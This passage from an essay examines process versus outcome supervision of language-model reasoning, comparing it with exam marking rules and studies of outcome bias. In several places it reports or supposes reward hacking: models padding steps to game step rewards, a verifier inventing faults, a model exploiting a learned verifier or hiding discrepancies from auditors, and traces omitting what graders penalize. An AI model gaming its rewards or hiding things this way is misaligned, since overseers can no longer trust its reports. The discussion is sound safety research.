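The mathematics is correct, but it describes averages. An individual flawed trace that reaches the right answer, like C, gets exactly as much credit as a sound one. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training, which would widen the gap between sound and flawed reasoning. But β could also rise, because training makes flawed traces less likely when they fail and more likely when they succeed. The remaining flaws will then tend to be ones that don't affect answers, and if β reaches α, training no longer pushes the model to remove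 them.

Wen and colleagues also tested their claim. The usual measure, Pass@K, counts a problem as solved if at least one of *K* attempts gives the right answer. By that measure, an untrained model often catches up with a trained one when both get many attempts, which led some researchers to conclude that training on answers adds no new reasoning ability. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the untrained model's successes were lucky, so their own measure, CoT-Pass@K, requires at least one attempt with both a right answer and a trace that a language model judges correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on answers stayed ahead of its untrained version for every *K* up to 1,024. The improvement began early in training.

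The result depends on how accurate the judge is. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested several judges, including the original one, by inserting errors into solutions to problems in three languages. Errors in the steps hardly affected how often the judges accepted a solution. Their verdicts depended mostly on whether the trace agreed with its answer, and the original judge passed most wrong answers. If a judge accepts nearly everything, CoT-Pass@K approaches Pass@K. The average difference between the two measures shrank from 19.7 points to 4.1 across two generations of models. Some of that drop may reflect better reasoning, but a judge that misses inserted errors can't measure how much.

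Wen and colleagues did check some of the judge's verdicts by hand, and others have also found sound steps behind right answers. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports valid reasoning behind most of the right answers in a random sample of outputs that its researchers inspected. Many steps can still be bad even when most right answers have valid reasoning behind them, as they were for the outcome-trained model that Uesato and colleagues studied.

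*Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) makes the narrower claim that training on answers made steps in grade-school problems more coherent, especially where the answer changed from wrong to right. The paper warns against treating coherence as correctness. In trace B, for example, the second step is coherent with the first, but the solution is wrong.

A different objection comes from *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), which finds that training on answers changes which outputs a model tends to produce, but not how the model internally represents errors in arithmetic. This bears on whether the model understands arithmetic better. It doesn't contradict the claim that the written steps improve, because a model can write sound steps more often without any new understanding.

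So training on answers probably does improve the average step, but it is uncertain by how much.

### Rewarding a whole proof

In November 2025, DeepSeek itself went beyond rewarding final answers. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that a right answer doesn't guarantee right reasoning, and that many mathematical tasks require a proof, with no short answer to check. They trained a verifier model to look for faults in a proof and score it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a serious flaw. They then used this score as a reward to train a second model to write proofs.

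The verifier could also have hacked its reward by giving a proof the right score and inventing faults to justify it, so the researchers added a check on whether the faults it reported were real. They also rewarded the proof-writing model for assessing its own work honestly, so it earned more reward if it found and fixed gaps before submitting a proof. The resulting system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for university students.

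This doesn't conflict with what DeepSeek said about process reward models earlier that year. The verifier reads the whole proof before scoring it, so nobody has to define a step, and the proof-writing model gains nothing by adding safe steps. The third problem remains, because the proof-writing model can learn to exploit any weakness in a learned verifier. DeepSeek kept improving the verifier with difficult new proofs as the proof-writing model got better.

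### The alignment case for process supervision

Some researchers favour process supervision for safety as well as accuracy. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun (2022), in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, argue that a powerful system trained on outcomes may learn to game the measures of those outcomes. Suppose a firm trains a model to look after its accounts and rewards it when auditors find no discrepancies. The model could earn the reward by keeping careful accounts or by hiding the discrepancies. If the firm instead rewards the model for each comparison of an invoice with a bank statement, the model has no such reason to hide anything.

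Stuhlmüller and Byun add that process supervision works where outcomes are unavailable or arrive too late, as with long-range forecasts and policy decisions. They also think developers will find it hard to abandon outcome-based systems once established, so the early choice matters. Lightman and colleagues also favor process supervision because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse.

The experiments on reward hacking are an obvious problem for this argument. Models have gamed step verdicts too, using padding and birthday greetings that were easy to spot. Convincing but faulty steps would be much harder to catch. Experts rewarding proofs in the 1880s, for example, would have rewarded Kempe's flawed proof of the four color theorem.

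Process supervision may also limit what a system can do. If a judge rejects every step she doesn't understand, the model can't learn good steps that are beyond her. If she accepts such steps because they tend to work, she is judging them by their outcomes again. The designs that ignore step scores unless the answer is right are harder to hack, but they also rely on outcomes. The model still gets most of its reward for reaching the required answer, which is the pressure that worried Stuhlmüller and Byun.

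Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, presents the approach as a modest way to avoid accidentally rewarding dangerous behaviour, not as a complete solution to safety. The evidence seems to support no more than that. The approach also assumes that the steps a judge sees are the ones that produced the result, which is often uncertain for a written trace.

Grading traces during training can also make them less informative, because a model may learn to leave out whatever a judge would mark down. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that it does not show its automated graders the trace. A developer who does the same can still reward good reasoning in a proof or explanation that the model submits as its answer.

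## How people's steps are faulted, compared with models' steps

Examiners were giving credit for written working long before language models existed. They have to decide how many marks to give a right answer with bad working, and how many to give sound work that follows a slip. Exam boards publish their rules for this, so we can use them to mark the four tank traces.

### Method marks and accuracy marks

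In AQA's *Notes and guidance* (2024), an English exam board explains to teachers how it marks a school certificate in further mathematics. It uses several kinds of mark, including:

- **Method marks**, for a correct method that could lead to a correct answer.
- **Accuracy marks**, for a correct result that follows from a correct method.
- **Follow-through marks**, for correct working after a mistake in an earlier step.

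When examiners judge whether a method "could lead to a correct answer", they ask whether it would work if carried out properly, not how likely this pupil is to succeed from here. Their test therefore differs from the rollout researchers' definition of a good step, despite the similar wording. A pupil who writes "240 ÷ 4 = 80" has chosen the right operation and gets the method mark, even though anyone who goes on to use the 80 will go wrong. Edexcel, another English board, defines a method mark in its *General Marking Guidance* as a mark for "knowing a method and attempting to apply it", without mentioning the answer.

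In one of AQA's examples of follow-through, pupils have to write down a matrix (a grid of numbers) and multiply it by another. One pupil writes down the wrong matrix but multiplies it correctly. She loses the mark for the matrix but gets the method mark and a follow-through mark for her answer, so she scores two out of three. A pupil who writes down the right matrix but gets part of the multiplication wrong also scores two.

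AQA is similarly lenient about copying errors. In another example, a pupil correctly works out 12.5, copies it as 15.2 and carries on. She gets every method mark, because the slip didn't make the question easier, and loses only the accuracy mark. (As printed, she also multiplies 15.2 by three fifths and gets 25.33 instead of 9.12. AQA doesn't comment on this, and it wouldn't change her method marks.)

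### Marking the tank traces

Suppose a mark scheme for the tank problem gives one method mark for subtracting a quarter of 240, another for subtracting a third of the result, and an accuracy mark for 120. Suppose also that the pupils write out their divisions, because an examiner couldn't tell from "A quarter is 80" alone whether a pupil divided by four and made an arithmetic error or divided by three.

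The Scottish exam board works differently. In SQA's *Mathematics Marking Guidance* (2024), a trivial slip such as 6 × 6 = 12 normally costs the pupil a mark, but the examiner must still mark everything after it. A Scottish scheme for the tank might have one mark for each subtraction, including its arithmetic. Here are both sets of marks next to two ways of scoring a model's trace:

| Trace | AQA's kinds of mark (out of 3) | SQA's rules (out of 2) | First-error label | Outcome credit for every step |
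|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound | 3 | 2 | No error | +0.577 |
| B: slip, then valid work | 2 | 1 | Step 1 | −1.732 |
| C: two slips that cancel | 2 | 0 | Step 1 | +0.577 |
| D: slip, then correction | 3 | 2 | Step 1 | +0.577 |

Both boards give B credit for its valid second step. A first-error label doesn't cover that step, and outcome credit penalizes it. When a pupil crosses out work and replaces it, both boards mark only the replacement. D's "no, 60" amounts to crossing out the 80, so D gets full marks.

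C is harder to mark. AQA says a pupil who has made a slip can't score the accuracy mark, which leaves C with its two method marks, although AQA probably meant slips that lead to wrong answers. C would also lose its second method mark if the pupil had divided 160 by four. Edexcel's *Mark Scheme* (2023), for a more basic qualification, is harsher. A right answer that clearly came from incorrect working gets no marks, and the examiner must refer it to a senior colleague. C could therefore score less than B, which has the wrong answer.

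SQA's marking symbols give more information than the total mark. A cross shows a lost mark, and a tick combined with a cross shows correct working that follows from an error. This is the distinction between native and accumulation errors. Another symbol marks correct working that is irrelevant or insufficient, such as converting the litres to centilitres, and another marks a missing step. A Scottish teacher who uses these symbols may label steps in more detail than many datasets do.

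The exam boards AQA and SQA mark correct answers without working differently. Unless the question asks for working or a proof, AQA normally gives full marks to a pupil who writes only "120", because it treats the method as implied. SQA normally gives no marks. AQA's rule is close to outcome supervision here, but only for right answers, since a pupil with a wrong answer can still earn method marks.

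Edexcel awards accuracy marks only to pupils who have earned the relevant method marks, so a pupil gets no credit for a lucky answer. The reward design in *StructReward* reverses this, counting matching steps only when the final answer is right, so a model gets no credit for steps that don't lead to it. Neither rule would suit the other's purpose very well, because an examiner wants to find out what a pupil can do, and a developer wants the model to solve the problem.

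### Preventing pupils from collecting marks

Examiners also face something like reward hacking. A pupil who isn't sure which method to use might write down several, hoping to get marks for whichever is right. When the methods conflict, AQA marks the one that leads to the pupil's final answer or, if there is no final answer, gives the lowest mark that any of them earns. SQA takes the lowest mark among attempts that use the same strategy, then the highest of those marks across different strategies.

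In SQA's own example, a pupil's two attempts with one strategy are worth 3 and 4 marks, and her two attempts with another are worth 1 and 5. The lower mark counts for each strategy, and she gets the higher of those two marks, which is 3. Trying a second strategy can't lower her mark, but leaving two attempts at the same strategy on the page can. A rule like this might help people judge a model's exploration, because a solver wouldn't lose marks for trying an approach and abandoning it.

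Pupils can't collect marks by padding either, because the scheme lists what earns a mark. But the scheme may omit a response that deserves credit. According to AQA's training material, senior examiners spend days after an exam looking through solutions and adding creditworthy responses that nobody had foreseen. They can also discuss unusual scripts individually. A fixed rule that compares a model's steps with one reference solution has no such procedure, so a sound solution by another route can earn too little.

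### Judging decisions by how they turned out

Examiners have written rules and usually a known answer, but in ordinary life people judge one another's reasoning with less guidance, and often after they know what happened. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether knowing the outcome affects people's judgments even when it shouldn't.

In the first of five experiments, 20 students read 15 short medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that keeps him from working. A bypass would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to operate. The students rated the quality of thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They also read the same case with a different outcome elsewhere in the questionnaire.

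The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Over all seven pairs of cases that differed only in the outcome, ratings were 0.70 points higher after a success. Students rated the successful version higher 44% of the time and lower 9% of the time. The researchers asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no, and those seven still showed the bias.

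A death might suggest that a physician missed something, since a real physician knows more than a short description contains. Another experiment used gambles to rule out this defense of the students. A man can have $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result affected their ratings even when he chose the $200, which they rated at 15.1 if he would have lost the gamble and 9.3 if he would have won.

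In the last experiment, the better decision had the worse result. Participants read about a fellow student who chooses which of two decks to draw from, and a red card wins $20 each for her and the participant. One deck is ordinary, and the other has an unknown mix of red and black. In one condition, she starts with the unknown deck, wins, switches to the ordinary deck and wins again. In another, she makes the same choices and loses both times. Switching makes more sense for the loser, because her first card was black, which is some evidence that the unknown deck has few red ones. But among the 29 people who read about the winner, 13 became more willing to let her choose for them and 1 became less willing. Among the 29 who read about the loser, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

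Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people recruited online. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier rating from memory. The average rating of the physician's decision was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. When the patient had made the decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90.

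That confirms the effect for this case, but the replication also complicates the idea that people know the outcome shouldn't count. Only 44 people said that it shouldn't, and they were biased too, with average ratings of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. Most of the others said that it should count, although they answered after giving their ratings and may have been justifying them. Experience doesn't seem to remove the bias either. *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study in which experienced pilots rated decisions in simulated flights more harshly when the outcome was bad.

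Outcomes also sway model judges, as the physics experiments with false reference answers showed, but the students' reliance on the outcome was in one respect harder to justify than the models'. If the reference answer is right, a wrong answer to a physics problem means that something in the solution is wrong, whereas a death during an operation with a known 8% risk doesn't mean that anyone made a mistake.

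### When the outcome is real evidence

Baron and Hershey think it is sometimes reasonable to judge a decision by its outcome. If a judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew, a bad outcome can suggest that the decision maker ignored a warning or took a large risk. Outcomes can also teach people about the odds they will face in similar decisions later. Baron and Hershey's experiments removed both uses by giving readers everything the decision maker knew and stating the probabilities.

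In *Judgment by Outcomes*, Lipshitz (1995) says that Hershey and Baron criticized other researchers' studies of how people judge by outcomes for failing to show that the judgements were biased. Lipshitz replied that such judgements are worth studying whether or not they are biased.

Hedden, who defends the time-slice view of rationality, makes a broader case for using hindsight. Hindsight bias, as Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe it, is the belief that an event is more predictable once it is known than it was before. For example, jurors who know that a train derailed tend to think that the railway company had stronger evidence of danger. Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, argues that this is often rational. Let *S* be how strongly someone's evidence supported a hypothesis *H*, from 0 to 1, and let *t* be some threshold. A judge shows hindsight bias if

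P(*S* > *t* | *H*) > P(*S* > *t*)

In words, learning that *H* is true makes the judge more confident that the earlier evidence strongly supported it.

Hedden gives two reasons why it should. First, jurors rarely have all the evidence that a railway worker had, and evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it. The derailment therefore suggests that the evidence the jurors haven't seen pointed to danger. Second, even a judge with all the evidence may be unsure what it supports. Suppose you analyse data on a chemical and a rare cancer, but can't remember which of two formulas to use. The first puts an exposed person's chance of getting the cancer at 99.9% and the second at 0.1%, and you think the two are equally likely to be right. If you then learn that an exposed person got the cancer, you should be 99.9% confident in the first formula.

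That second reason applies directly to steps in mathematics. A judge who can't tell whether a difficult step is sound should become more confident in it when she learns that it led to the right answer. How much more confident depends on how often unsound steps would also have led to it.

It also depends on how much she could already see. In the invented tank figures, the solver slips on the first step a quarter of the time, and gets the wrong answer 5/8 of the time after a slip and 1/8 of the time otherwise. If a judge learns only that the answer is wrong, her confidence that the first step was a slip should rise from 25% to

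(¼ × ⅝) / (¼ × ⅝ + ¾ × ⅛) = 0.625

But if she has read the first step and knows that a quarter of 240 is 60, the answer gives her no further evidence about whether that step is true. An outcome is therefore useful evidence about a step when the judge hasn't seen the step or can't assess it, and bad steps lead to bad outcomes more often than good ones do. Readers of the roulette case already knew the odds, so Hedden's argument doesn't excuse them for thinking less of the man who lost.

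Legal scholars have suggested hiding outcomes from jurors to prevent hindsight bias, but Hedden thinks this may make verdicts less accurate. Wittlin, in *Hindsight Evidence*, similarly argues that a bad outcome can be evidence of a bad decision. Someone who wants the best overall estimate of whether a reasoning step is sound should use the final answer if it's available. Testing how well a judge reads steps requires hiding the answer, because otherwise the judge may rely on it alone. One could do both by recording the judge's verdict before revealing the answer.

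### When mathematicians disagree

Hiding the final answer doesn't guarantee that judges will agree about the reasoning. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos, Weber and Alcock (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, and the mathematicians who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

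The people who accepted the argument seem to have had a different standard for how much a proof may leave unsaid. The researchers showed them a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, and most kept their verdict. If they had simply missed a gap, they should have changed their minds.

When annotators of models' solutions disagree, researchers often collect more opinions. That helps when annotators have overlooked something, but it helps less when they have different standards, because a majority vote then depends on which kind of mathematician is in the majority. A process reward model trained on such labels would learn the majority's standard, and its scores would not show that competent people had rejected that standard. It would be better to tell annotators how much justification a step needs, as *Hard2Verify* did with its strict rule for unproved claims.

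### Holding people accountable for process or outcome

Psychologists have also studied what happens when people know in advance what they will be judged on. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared people who expected to be judged on how they made a decision with people who expected to be judged on its results. After learning that a product they had invested in was doing badly, those judged on process were less inclined to keep putting money into it. Being judged on results gives people a reason to gamble on a recovery. When they are judged on process instead, they can admit that the investment has failed without admitting that they decided badly.

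That seems to support process supervision, but only within limits. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed research on accountability and concluded that only some kinds make people think harder and more self-critically. Accountability works best when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and about how they decide. It also helps if they don't know the audience's views, because people who do tend to say what the audience wants to hear.

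A model in training is usually in that less favourable position. Training makes whatever the judge scores highly more common, so after enough updates the model's outputs fit the judge's preferences, even if the model has no information about the judge. This may be why a process reward that would improve a person's thinking can lead a model to write safe, empty steps. A person who expects one evaluation from an unknown panel has little chance to learn its weaknesses, whereas a model may get millions of scores from the same judge.

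### Hedden's and Podgorski's norms as ways of scoring steps

These practices roughly parallel the positions in the philosophers' dispute about process norms. Scoring a step by rollouts resembles applying Hedden's derivative norms, because both depend on where reasoning tends to lead. Inspecting a step is closer to applying Podgorski's basic norms, which reasoning can meet or violate regardless of where it leads.

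Hedden's norm differs from a rollout score, though, because it concerns fit with the evidence rather than the number of right answers. In the tank problem this makes no difference, because the wording settles the answer. But when Ruth approved her supplier's sixty-first invoice, her belief was false even though it fitted her evidence.

Hedden also evaluates patterns, while a rollout score evaluates a particular prefix. C's wrong division had the highest advantage of any step in the tank example, but dividing carelessly is a bad pattern because it would lead to wrong answers over a thousand problems. Uniform outcome credit is crude for any single trace, but it comes closer to Hedden's norm when averaged over a whole training run.

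Inspection covers only some of what Podgorski requires. His norms depend on why a person moves from one thought to the next, but an inspector sees only the written lines, so she would pass every line the pupil wrote above the copied answer.

Examiners take a different approach when they award separate marks for method and accuracy. This resembles Thorstad's level separation, which judges an inquiry and the resulting belief separately. The resemblance is closest in trace B, where the pupil keeps her method marks but loses the mark for the answer. It is weaker where an exam board makes the accuracy mark depend on the method.

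### Blame and adjustment

When a teacher faults a pupil for writing "a quarter is 80", she may mean both that the line is false and that the pupil was careless and should have known better. The charge of carelessness assumes that the pupil could have done the division properly. A pupil who had thirty seconds left, or who was holding four other figures in her head, deserves less blame for the same line. Examiners mostly ignore these circumstances because they mark what is on the paper, and in that respect their work is more like labelling than blaming.

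Models have different limits from people. A model's earlier lines normally remain available while it writes, so it has less need than a person to hold figures in memory, though it may still overlook or misuse one. A developer can also limit how much a model writes, so a shorter trace may result from that limit rather than from carelessness.

People can also explain themselves. If the pupil says that she misread the quarter as a third, the teacher may decide that she made a reading error and can divide. Her explanation may not be accurate, since people sometimes invent reasons afterwards. Lerner and Tetlock also found that people who have to justify a decision they have already made often become more defensive about it. A model can produce an explanation on request too, but it would be new text, and a judge would have as much reason to check whether it was faithful as with the original trace.

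The greatest difference is in what happens after a step is faulted. Training changes a model's weights so that similar steps become more or less likely, rather than blaming the model for the step. If a teacher took marks off B's correct division because the final answer was wrong, B could fairly complain. When outcome-based training penalizes a model's correct step for the same reason, developers mostly rely on other traces to correct the error.

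Some human penalties work more like training. Baron and Hershey point out that it can make sense to punish people more severely for worse consequences, because it's hard to learn what they knew and a simple rule sets a clear precedent. A firm might dismiss any trader who loses more than a certain amount, to make the others careful. That may be a sensible policy, but it doesn't mean that a trader who lost the money through bad luck reasoned badly.
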